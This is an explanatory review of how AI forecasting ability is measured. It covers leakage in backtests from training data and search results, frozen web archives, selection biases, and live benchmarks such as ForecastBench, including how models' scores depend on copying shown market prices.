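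A model's release date is a safer limit, because the weights normally don't change afterwards. Developers can still add news to a chatbot's hidden instructions, though. The Claude app's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Using only events after the release also leaves few questions, and a comparison of several models needs events that are new to all of them. Question sets therefore expire quickly. In April 2026, Liptay and colleagues published 1,417 questions from October 2025. By then, Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, already appeared to be using knowledge of later events to answer them.

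Daily Oracle, the set of questions that Dai and colleagues generated from news articles, gives an idea of how much training data matters. They tested eight models, without search, on events from January 2020 to December 2024. Over that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gets 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4, whose cutoff was April 2023, answered 71% of the multiple-choice questions about 2021 correctly but only 52% of those about 2024. If the questions were equally hard, a backtest on 2021 would have overstated GPT-4's accuracy on new events by about 19 percentage points.

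Losing access to the answers explains only part of the decline. Accuracy began to slip before the cutoffs, perhaps because the training data covered the most recent events less fully, and in several models it kept falling long afterwards. Giving the models five relevant articles helped but did not stop the decline. Even when they could read the article that contained the answer, most models did slightly worse on later questions than on earlier ones. Some of the drop also comes from models refusing to answer, which Dai and colleagues counted as an error. Largely for this reason, Mixtral-8x7B scored 36% on the true-or-false questions for 2024, well below what guessing would achieve.

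Comparing old and new models is difficult even when no answer has leaked, because the newer model has more recent information about the world, which improves its forecasts without improving its judgment.

### Asking a model to forget

If a model already knows the answers to the many old questions available, a simple solution would be to tell it to ignore those answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, of which 201 had resolved before every model's stated cutoff and 276 after. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. A model that could do this should score about equally well on both groups.

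None of them did. Without the instruction, the models' average Brier score was about 0.11 on the old questions and 0.24 on the new ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap, leaving an average difference of about 0.07, several times the usual difference between two leading models. The remaining 52% is a share of the original gap, though it is sometimes quoted as a difference in Brier scores.

Early forecasts by Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new ones, which suggests that the new questions were not much harder. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that were new to both.

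The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics questions, probably because wars and elections appear in so many training documents. This is a problem for forecasting benchmarks, which include many questions about politics.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues also asked for written reasoning, about 98% of the explanations contained no reference to later facts, yet the gap persisted. It was largest for reasoning models, whose explanations showed the fewest signs of later knowledge. When asked how likely Russia and Ukraine were to have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a rough base rate of 10% to 20% from past wars, then answered 4%.

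The single case proves little, since 4% was a reasonable forecast anyway. Li and colleagues' other example is weaker still, because they treat the November 2024 ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon as unknown to the same model, although they list the model's cutoff as January 2025. The scores on hundreds of questions are much better evidence than either example.

### Search results from the future

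A forecasting agent also needs to search the web, and in a backtest it should find only pages from before the simulated date. Many researchers have relied on the date filters of ordinary search engines to ensure this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched Google for pages from before the question opened and collected about 100 pages. They then used a language model to check each page for information from after that date.

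It found leaked information in a third of the pages. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a strong clue to the outcome, and for 41% at least one page stated it outright. The corresponding figures for DuckDuckGo were worse, at 81% and 55%. The model that rated the pages matched human annotators' ratings only 76% of the time, but when they disagreed, they usually differed by only one grade, and the model was fairly reliable at spotting pages that gave the answer.

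There are several ways for this to happen:

- Someone updates an old page. One question asked in 2021 whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database from 2017 whose editors had kept adding launches through 2023.
- An old article has a new sidebar. For the same question, a 2016 article appeared next to a link about a launch in December 2023.
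- The page has the wrong date. One that claimed its last update was in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- A page gives the answer by leaving something out. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which settles whether there was a war by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts. They used 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page revealed the answer, and gave the model gpt-oss-120b different selections of the pages.

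| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong clues or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

A score of 0.108 would look like excellent forecasting if nobody checked the pages for leaks. The experiment overstates the usual effect of leakage, though, because it used only questions whose answers had leaked and removed all the harmless pages. On these questions, an agent that read ten of the hundred pages at random would find the answer only about a quarter of the time. A good search engine would probably rank pages with the answer near the top, so the real figure may be higher. The harmless pages also did not improve the score, so gpt-oss-120b may be unusually bad at using ordinary evidence.

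Even with a perfect date filter, the search engine's ranking of old pages would still leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, and got prominent results about American politics. One explained how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date unless one knows about the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan", restricted to before December 2018, prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology.

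### Frozen copies of the web

Saving web pages before the outcome exists is the strongest protection against later edits. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced a backtest in which every question comes with tens of thousands of saved pages. The first version had 299 questions. The second is Liptay and colleagues' set of 1,417 questions, with an average of about 10,100 saved pages per question.

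Agents search these pages through a program called RetroSearch. As FutureSearch describes it, the program sends the agent's query to a live search service, removes every result it has no saved copy of, and writes new summaries from the saved text. This keeps out later edits, but it doesn't fix the ranking problem, because today's search engine still decides the order. Paleka and colleagues suggest older or simpler search methods, which would avoid that problem but might find worse evidence.

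Other researchers use similar protections. Chandak and colleagues search monthly snapshots of news articles and leave a one-month gap before the deadline, so a slightly misdated article does no harm. *FutureSim* replays the news from January to March 2026 in order, with questions resolving along the way. Its best agent was right only 25% of the time, and many agents had worse calibration than a constant forecast. FABench, from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combines an archive with live search results that a program screens for later information. This gives agents more to read, but the test then depends on how well the program screens the results.

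Freezing the web does not prevent leakage from a model's training data. The questions in the third version of FutureSearch's benchmark date from late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5, the best single model on it, has a May 2026 training cutoff. FutureSearch therefore looked for signs that the model had learned the outcomes in training. Opus 5 got all five forced-choice questions about events in May wrong, such as who won the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision. It also made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of its rivals, and its lead was no larger on the questions closest to its cutoff.

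The five quiz questions are weak evidence, since Li and colleagues found that a model's forecasts can benefit from knowledge that doesn't appear in its reasoning. The timing check is better because it tests the forecasts themselves. Leaked outcomes should help most on questions that resolved soon after the snapshot, but the forecasts didn't show this pattern. FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't rule out a milder advantage, in which Opus 5's better knowledge of the spring's news helped it search more effectively.

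### Questions that give themselves away

Some questions give away their own answers, even without leaks from training data or search. Daily Oracle's question about a unanimous committee vote is one example. Another is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the Daily Oracle questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they acknowledge that the estimate is subjective.

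They also ran a more objective test, in which they trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier Daily Oracle questions and had it answer later ones without any articles. It could hardly know anything about events in 2024, but it got up to 80% of the four-option questions right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model Dai and colleagues tested, got 62% on the 2024 questions. The comparison is a bit unfair because Claude wasn't trained on the dataset, but it shows how much a model can score from wording alone. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, the small model got 55% and 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

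So the accuracy figures for Daily Oracle are weak evidence of how well the models forecast. The decline in accuracy over time is more reliable, because the same shortcuts were presumably available throughout.

Using only questions that have already resolved can reveal their answers, even when the wording is perfect. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a backtest in 2025. The answer had to be No, because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. A question like whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can only resolve early as Yes. If there are 100 such questions and three of the events happen in the first year, the questions resolved that year will include three Yes answers and no No answers.

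Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another. Test designers can avoid this problem by using a question only if its answer would be known by the time of the test, however it resolved. FutureSearch's 1,499 questions meet this condition, since all their deadlines have passed. Anyone building a backtest from news or lists of resolved markets has to check that each question meets it.

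News coverage creates a subtler selection bias. Newspapers write less about a company after it shuts down, so software that generates questions from later articles will seldom produce one about its revenue. That question would have been reasonable a year earlier, and the answer, zero, would have been surprising. A backtest can therefore leave out the events that forecasters found hardest to foresee.

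### The danger of testing on one period

Even a backtest without leaks can give a reckless forecaster a high score when many answers depend on one event, as many did on the Gaza ceasefire. In September 2024, a forecaster who assumed the right winner of the presidential election would have outscored an honest one on questions about American policy in 2025, because the honest forecaster had to average over both possible results.

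Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins, and the same example works with Brier scores. Suppose one hidden coin flip decides whether every event in a set has a two-thirds chance or every event has a one-third chance. A forecaster who doesn't know the result of the flip should always say 50%, which scores 0.25. A second forecaster who always says two-thirds scores 0.222 if that is the true chance and 0.333 if it isn't, for an average of 0.278. The second forecaster does worse on average, but with enough questions has about a 50% chance of beating the first.

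One election can affect many questions from the same months, so adding more questions from those months doesn't help. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several separate periods, each with its own simulated date, so that one election can affect only one period. FutureSearch's 1,417 questions all cover the same 11 weeks.

### Claims of human-level accuracy

Several teams have used backtests to argue that AI forecasts about as well as people do. Leakage is a bigger problem when comparing bots with people than when comparing two bots. The same leak may help both bots, so their ranking can still be accurate, but it can't have helped people who made their forecasts before the event.

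The early claims are now mostly of historical interest. Halawi and colleagues' *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) claimed only to come close to the human crowd. The dataset in which 3.8% of the questions had resolved early comes from that paper. Later that year, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety published *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Their system scored 0.0999 on 177 Metaculus questions, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. It beat the crowd, with 0.0934, only after a statistical correction that they did not apply to the crowd's forecasts. Halawi then found that the result did not hold on different questions, and critics pointed to leaks through the search results and the model's cutoff.

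The correction is called Platt scaling, and a common version multiplies the log odds of each forecast by a constant:

log[p′ / (1 − p′)] = d × log[p / (1 − p)].

With d = √3, a forecast of 70% becomes 81%, and 30% becomes 19%. This helps if the forecasts are too cautious, as those of language models often are. The adjustment adds no information about the event, so for a fair comparison, human forecasts should be adjusted in the same way.

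Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, make a much more careful case. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, has ten agents research each question independently. A supervising agent looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them, and Platt scaling adjusts the result. These are its main results:

| Test | Forecasts scored | AIA Forecaster | Comparison |
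|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set | 498 | 0.108 | Superforecasters, 0.111 |
| ForecastBench, market questions only | 76 | 0.075 | Superforecasters, 0.074 |
| Heavily traded markets, backtest | 1,610 | 0.126 | Market price, 0.111 |
| Heavily traded markets, live | 64 | 0.100 | Market price, 0.111 |

Alur and colleagues call the AIA Forecaster statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This is weaker than showing that the two are equal, since a test with limited data may miss a real difference. They also applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' predictions, and the AIA Forecaster stayed ahead even with the scaling constant that worked best for the superforecasters.

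The system also saw market prices on the market questions in the first two rows. Without them, it would have scored about 0.085 on those 76 questions, clearly worse than the superforecasters' 0.074. Its score over the full 498 questions would have risen only to about 0.109, so the prices matter much more for the second row than for the first.

To look for leaks, Alur and colleagues had a language model check the search results for later information, and estimate that about 1.65% contain some. They checked 502 of its verdicts by hand:

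| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Checker raised a flag | 16 | 65 |
| Checker raised no flag | 9 | 412 |

Alur and colleagues say this detector has high recall, but it missed 9 of the 25 leaks. The 1.65% estimate is also hard to reconcile with the table, because 9 of the 421 unflagged items (2.1%) contained leaks, and the rate among flagged items was far higher. The estimate may count individual results differently, and the numbers are small enough that chance could explain some of the difference.

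A low leak rate per search result can also affect many questions. If the ten agents each saw five results for each question and leaks occurred at random, then at a rate of 1.65%, 56% of questions would have at least one leak. Real leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the true share should be lower.

When Alur and colleagues removed everything the checker had flagged, the score of a simpler version of their system went from 0.1159 to 0.1161. When they instead assumed a forecast of 50% on every question with five or more flags, it rose to 0.1166. They call this the worst case, but the effect could be larger because the checker missed more than a third of the leaks in the audit. Still, the rise to 0.1166 is only a fifth of the system's lead over the superforecasters, so a mediocre forecaster would need a lot of undetected leakage to score this well.

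The live test also supports them. Outcomes could not leak into it, and the system still slightly beat the market. Without search, the system scored a very poor 0.361, so the benefit of searching can't come only from leaks. But as Alur and colleagues say, 64 markets are too few to show whether the system is more accurate than the market price. On the larger backtest with heavily traded markets, the system was less accurate than the price. That set also has a selection problem, because it consists of markets that resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025. A market with a later deadline could usually be included only if the event had happened by then.

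Metaculus considers this the best of the backtested claims but does not accept it as proof. It objects that the live test compared the system with a market rather than with superforecasters, that the sample was small, and that people still led the live leaderboards when it reviewed the evidence in spring 2026. These objections are fair, but they show only that the backtest can't settle how the system compares with superforecasters, not that the system is worse.

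A newer backtest, FABench, has the same limits. Its three best agents scored slightly better than the market consensus on 54 questions linked to Polymarket. With so few questions, agents that forecast somewhat worse than the market could still take a slight lead by chance.

### Do backtests predict live results?

FutureSearch argues that careful backtests can predict live performance. Wildman and colleagues reported that forecasts made with frozen web pages gave results comparable to those of forecasts made on the live web before the events, and FutureSearch says the two methods also rank systems similarly. FutureSearch developed its bot mainly on past questions, and the bot then led 163 entrants in Metaculus' summer 2026 tournament. The bot has since fallen to second of 284, about 20 points behind the leader's 5,803.

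This is good evidence that backtesting is compatible with excellent live results, but weaker evidence that it caused them. The bot may have done well because its developers are experienced and use strong models. Some hobbyists who never backtest also do well in these tournaments. A better test would check, across many pairs of bots, whether the difference in backtest scores predicts the difference in live scores. Metaculus lists this as an open question.

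Even without that evidence, backtests are clearly useful for measuring the effect of a particular change. FutureSearch ran the same models with the same prompts in its own agent program and in the programs supplied by the models' developers. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 with its developer's program, at about four times the cost, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at the same effort setting. A live tournament could hardly have isolated the effect of the program. Any leak would probably have affected a model's results in both programs about equally, although a program that searches more also has more chances to find leaked information.

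Even if no information has leaked, a team that tries hundreds of changes on the same questions will keep some that worked only by luck. FutureSearch acknowledges this risk and treats live tournaments as the final test.

### Training on past questions

Researchers can also use past questions to teach a model to forecast. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their roughly 52,000 questions generated from news articles. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens the ones that earn more reward. The model gave each of its answers a probability q, and its reward was 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer was right and −q² if it was wrong.

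This reward encourages honest probabilities but gives the model little incentive to work on hard questions. If its answer has a chance c of being right and it states a probability q, the expected reward is 2cq − q². That is highest at q = c, where it equals c². Finding a better answer that raises the chance from 5% to 10% therefore adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward. Chandak and colleagues found that models trained on this reward alone explored too little on hard questions, while models trained only to be right became badly calibrated. Adding the two rewards worked best. The same improvement then adds 0.0575, and the expected reward is still highest when the model states its true chance of being right.

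Chandak and colleagues tested the trained model, OpenForecaster8B, on events from May to August 2025, using different news outlets from those in training. Qwen3's developers released the original model in April 2025, and the training questions stopped that same month, so neither should have contained the outcomes. They report that the trained model matched much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration. Its long-range forecasts also contradicted each other less often.

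This suggests that a model can learn something useful from generated questions, despite their flaws. But training on news up to April 2025 also gives a model newer facts, which could help it predict events that summer even if its judgment stayed the same. Newer facts are a weaker explanation for the gains in calibration, because those carried over to benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. The model seems to have at least learned to judge better how likely its own answers were to be right.

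## Live benchmarks on events that have not happened

A live benchmark collects forecasts before the outcome exists, so neither a model's training data nor a search engine can contain the answer, but the scores take weeks, months or years to arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one such benchmark, ForecastBench, since July 2024. The institute publishes the forecasts, code and scoring rules so outsiders can check what the scores measure.

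### One round of ForecastBench

A new round takes place every two weeks. It has 500 questions, half the number in the original design. A program fills in 250 dataset questions from templates and takes 250 market questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, set out the standard schedule. For the round of 28 September 2025, it gives these dates:

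| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 18 September | A program draws the questions and records the price of each market question |
| 28 September, 00:00 UTC | The questions become public |
| 28 September, 23:59 UTC | Forecasts are due |
| 29 September | The institute publishes the forecasts |
| 12 October | Scoring begins |
| 17 November | Models that entered with this round join the ranking |

In rounds with a human panel, the ten-day lead leaves time to survey the human forecasters. Karger and colleagues give teams with AI systems only the last 24 hours, to make the test harder to game. Each market question needs one forecast, while each dataset question needs up to eight, for different dates.

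In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give six examples from this round. One dataset question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley on 28 October. Another was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before 27 December, and a third was whether a measure of expected inflation would be higher after a year. By 17 November, only the swimming question had reached its date. A new model's first ranking is therefore based on short-range questions, and its ten-year forecasts will not count until the 2030s.

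The institute waits 50 days because earlier rankings are too unstable, but the rankings still change after that. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark, reports that the institute found that only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter for market questions at 50 days stay there. A preliminary leaderboard ranks a system on dataset questions alone once at least 225 of them have resolved.

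### What can still leak

In a live round, web pages also can't have been edited after the event, and question writers can't already know the answer. But a question can still be open when there is little left to forecast. One market question in the September round was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel between 2 June and 30 September 2025. By the day forecasts were due, 118 of the 121 days had passed, so the main task was to count the casualties so far. There is also little room for judgment in the other two market examples, which were whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether the US would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu by the end of 2025.

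The recorded price cannot contain the outcome either, but it can provide most of the information needed for a good forecast, because it reflects what many traders know. It is also ten days old when forecasts are due. On 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found that the recorded price had a Brier score of 0.084, while the price on the due date had a score of 0.077. A system with web access can get that improvement just by looking up the current price.

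Live tests can also have the same selection problem as backtests, because the long-range questions that resolve early include too many Yes answers. Karger and colleagues' original scoring rule largely avoided this by comparing forecasts on open market questions with the platform's crowd forecast from the day before, then with the real outcome once the question resolved. However, a forecaster who was right when the crowd was wrong scored poorly until then. The current ranking seems to count only resolved questions, because the 2024 human panel's market score is based on 57 of its 90 market questions.

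### Adjusting for difficulty

Forecasters who enter in different rounds answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. ForecastBench handles this in two ways. For dataset questions, it treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and an error:

score of forecaster j on question i = αⱼ + γᵢ + error.

The program finds the values that fit all the scores best. A low αⱼ means a good forecaster, and a high γᵢ means a hard question. Statisticians call these two-way fixed effects. Here is an invented example with three models and four questions:

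| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.10 | 0.20 | | | 0.15 |
| Middle model | | 0.16 | 0.30 | | 0.23 |
| New model | | | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The middle model beat the old one by 0.04 on the question they shared, and the new model beat the middle one by 0.05 on the question those two shared. The method therefore puts the new model 0.09 ahead of the old one, although they have no question in common and the new model's raw average is twice as bad.

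With thousands of questions, luck on any one matters much less, but the result still depends on the models in the middle. Suppose the middle model's knowledge was out of date by question 3, which made its score there 0.02 worse. Question 3 would then look harder than it was, and the new model would get 0.02 of undeserved credit. To limit this, the institute leaves models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that fewer shared questions mean less confidence in the ranking. GPT-4.5, the best model in their October 2025 results, shared no questions with the superforecasters it was compared with.

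Market questions have a ready-made measure of difficulty, the squared error of the market itself. If f is the forecast, m the market price on the due date and o the outcome, the adjusted score is

(f − o)² − (m − o)².

Suppose the due-date price is 80% and a forecaster says 70%. If the event happens, the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05, which is worse than the market. If it does not happen, the score is 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15, which is better. For a forecast f, a due-date price m and a true probability p, the expected adjusted score is (f − p)² − (m − p)². Copying the due-date price always scores zero, and a forecaster can expect a negative score only if f is closer to p than m is. According to Dominus, this is why the institute chose the rule.

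The subtraction doesn't change the rankings when everyone answers the same questions, since every forecaster's average falls by the same amount. Vaticinus Research (2026) confirmed this on 25 rounds in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. The adjustment matters only for comparisons across rounds. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, difficulty-adjusted rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true order of skill, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted rankings.

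Subtracting the market's squared error from a forecaster's favors anyone who happened to get harder questions. Dominus found that when the market's error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067, so subtracting the full 0.10 overcorrects. The bias was tiny for the superforecasters, and correcting for it would change their lead over the market from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

### The Brier Index

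ForecastBench's leaderboard now reports scores on a scale where higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

A constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5, so its index is 50. Perfect forecasts get 100, and forecasts that are always certain and wrong get 0. A forecaster who says 70% for every event that happens and 30% for every event that does not has a Brier score of 0.09 and an index of 70. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, warn that an index of 70 does not mean 70% of the answers were right. A forecaster who says 51% for events that happen and 49% for the rest is always on the right side of 50%, but has an index of only 51.

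The Forecasting Research Institute also wrote that the index is strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index reduces to the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The institute published a correction. The error does not affect the ranking because the program averages the squared errors before taking the square root, so a lower Brier score always means a higher index.

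A more practical problem is that the index can change even when the forecasts do not. To put market scores on this scale, the institute adds back the average difficulty of the resolved market questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. The superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 becomes 0.0596, an index of 75.6. In April, the same forecasts had an index of 80.3. The index fell because the average difficulty rose by 37%. Index values can therefore be compared only if they were calculated on the same day. Even then, a one-point gap corresponds to a different Brier difference at the top of the scale than in the middle.

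### What the shown price is worth

Systems on the main leaderboard, which allows any tools, get the recorded price along with each market question. In October 2025, GPT-4.5, released that February, was ahead of several newer models on these questions. Bastani and colleagues found that it was mostly repeating the price it was shown. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, differed from them by a median of half a percentage point, and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. They call this a shortcut that works but reveals little about the model's abilities.

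Dominus worked out what the shortcut is worth by calculating the index of a forecaster who submits the price unchanged. These are the figures for market questions in August 2026:

| Forecasts | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, no price shown (median) | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, price shown (median) | 68.1 |
| Shown price, copied | 70.9 |
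| Due-date price, copied | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 panel | 75.6 |
| Best system from the company Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Dominus compared paired runs on the same questions and found that seeing the price raised the index by a median of 15.7 points, slightly less than the gap between the two medians in the table. The typical baseline model would still score better by just copying the price. Its index of 68.1 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.102, while copying gets about 0.085.

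Bastani and colleagues ran these models without access to news, so the 51.5 does not prove that the models have no judgment. For a model with an old training cutoff, the price may be the only recent information available. A well-informed person who had gone a year without news would probably also benefit a lot from seeing it. The comparison shows how much of a good market score can come from the price, but not how well a model with web access would do without it.

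Dominus then tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. Each entry's questions were resampled 2,000 times to check whether its average adjusted score differed reliably from zero. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

Dominus describes these 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the due-date price, which is zero on the adjusted scale and which no forecaster was given. The shown price is easier to beat by about 0.008. The 527 entries also seem to include runs in which ForecastBench withheld the price, since Dominus does not mention removing them and the leaderboard listed only 273 entries. Most entries on that leaderboard still did poorly, with 204 (75%) scoring no better than the shown price. This comparison is simpler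 and has no significance test, but it is closer to Dominus's claim.

The finding that nobody beat the price is weaker. With 527 tests, a single winner would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to be significant after correction for multiple testing. The two strongest entries were Cassi's system, with a lead of 0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters, with a lead of 0.017 (p = 0.017). Both would be significant without the correction. Dominus argues that it should not apply to them, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had come top on largely the same data.

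About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. These questions did little to distinguish forecasters, because the Brier score barely penalizes small errors. If the superforecasters' lead of 0.017 came entirely from the other half of their questions, it would average about 0.035 on those. The near-certain questions also make it hard to detect whether a system copied the market price. One anonymous system was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its questions, but two independent forecasters will often both give a Mars landing a 1% chance. Dominus accepts that a forecast's closeness to the price does not show how the system reached it, and that the experiment with and without prices covers only ForecastBench's own models.

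Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, used a measure that forecasters cannot improve by copying the market price. It first predicted outcomes from the price alone, then added a forecaster's probabilities and calculated how much better the predictions became. Over 25 rounds, ForecastBench's own model runs improved the average log-likelihood by about 0.001, which is equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome by roughly 0.1%. Newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters improved the average log-likelihood by about 0.09, equivalent to nearly 10%.

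The human figure comes from 23 people in a single round. On the same 56 questions, the 95% interval for their advantage over the models ran from 0.004 to 0.177, so its size is very uncertain. The near-zero result for models is more reliable, but again it mostly describes models without news. Systems from outside teams, many of which do their own research, averaged 0.004, but that positive average disappears when the best round is removed.

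### Why the institute shows the price

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that market questions matter to the benchmark because they often require judgment about novel, one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up figures and base rates, where language models have an advantage.

Hiding the price from a system with web access would also achieve little, because the system could find the market by itself. Bastani and colleagues expect models to look up markets increasingly often without being told to. The institute told Dominus that it uses the due-date price as the reference because systems with tools could have looked it up. The baseline models could not, so their separate leaderboard uses two-way fixed effects on market questions too.

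Some teams openly use the market price in their forecasts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe an earlier Cassi system that compared its finished forecast with the market price and had a language model reconsider the forecast if the two were far apart. This improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. Using the market this way is sensible if the goal is only the most accurate probability, but it makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of how well the system can judge events that no market covers.

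A market question with the price shown measures whether a forecaster can improve on an estimate that is already good. That takes judgment, but most of the index comes from the estimate. Dominus suggests marking on the leaderboard the score a forecaster would get by copying the price, which would take almost no effort. Running the best research systems on some questions with markets blocked from their searches would help even more. The institute plans to retire the baseline leaderboard, where models without the price currently appear, so comparing models with and without the price could become harder.

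### Other live benchmarks

Prophet Arena, described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), adds 20 events a day from prediction markets and collects forecasts at several times before each event resolves. One search agent gathers the news for each event, and every model receives the same results along with the latest prices and trading volumes, so differences in score should come from judgment rather than research. Yang and colleagues also score the market prices as forecasts, for comparison with the models. They calculate what each model would have earned by betting on its forecasts, so a model that only copies the price would have no bets to make.

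By 11 October 2025, Prophet Arena had 1,367 resolved events containing 72,136 yes-or-no markets. The number of events is the better measure of how much evidence there is, because markets on the same event are closely related. Many models had small calibration errors, but as the outcome approached, their forecasts updated on new information more slowly than the markets did. These results are more than a year old, and newer models may now update as quickly as the markets.

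In FutureX, models give answers instead of probabilities. The benchmark draws on 195 websites and has four levels, from single-choice questions to open-ended ones about volatile quantities. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) gives the levels' weights in the overall score as 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The range of formats is a welcome change from yes-or-no questions, but FutureX cannot measure calibration, because an answer gets the same credit whether the model would assign it a probability of 51% or 99%.

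Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026), at Google and the University of Virginia, describe *LEAF* as a living benchmark. They regularly add new questions about markets, politics, weather and electricity, all from after the tested models' training cutoffs. But the outcomes are already known when the models answer, so LEAF is a regularly updated backtest and needs protection against leaks of later information. One agent collects news from before each simulated date, and two other agents check every item and its publication date. In an audit of 500 items by 47 specialists, these checks cut the share containing later information from 8.6% to 1.6%, but the publication date was still right for only 81%.

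With this news, the best commercial models improved by about 25% at forecasting events and 30% at forecasting the direction of a trend. For exact market prices, most of the 16 models failed to beat naive methods such as repeating the last price. In tests by Tan and colleagues, models performed on average 147% better on stock movements from before their training cutoffs, which shows why the questions need refreshing.

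| | ForecastBench | Prophet Arena | FutureX | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made before the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New material | 500 questions every two weeks | 20 events a day | Every week | Regular updates |
| Evidence | Any tools, plus the shown price | Same news and prices for all | Own research | Same dated news for all |
| Response | Probability | Probability | Answer | Probability, direction or value |

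A model can do well on one live benchmark and badly on another. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents on FutureX, ForecastBench and their own set of Polymarket questions in August and September 2026. DeepForecaster-PPO is a small model they trained for forecasting.

| Model | FutureX, exact answers | ForecastBench, Brier score | Polymarket questions, Brier score |
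|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 0.175 | 0.172 |
| DeepForecaster-PPO | 81.1% | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.7% | 0.199 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 0.184 | 0.205 |

Kimi-K2.6 leads on FutureX, and DeepForecaster-PPO leads on ForecastBench and the Polymarket questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly beats GPT-5.5 on the Polymarket questions but loses to it on ForecastBench. The comparison leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. The FutureX column also seems to cover only the easiest level, which has a tenth of the official weight.

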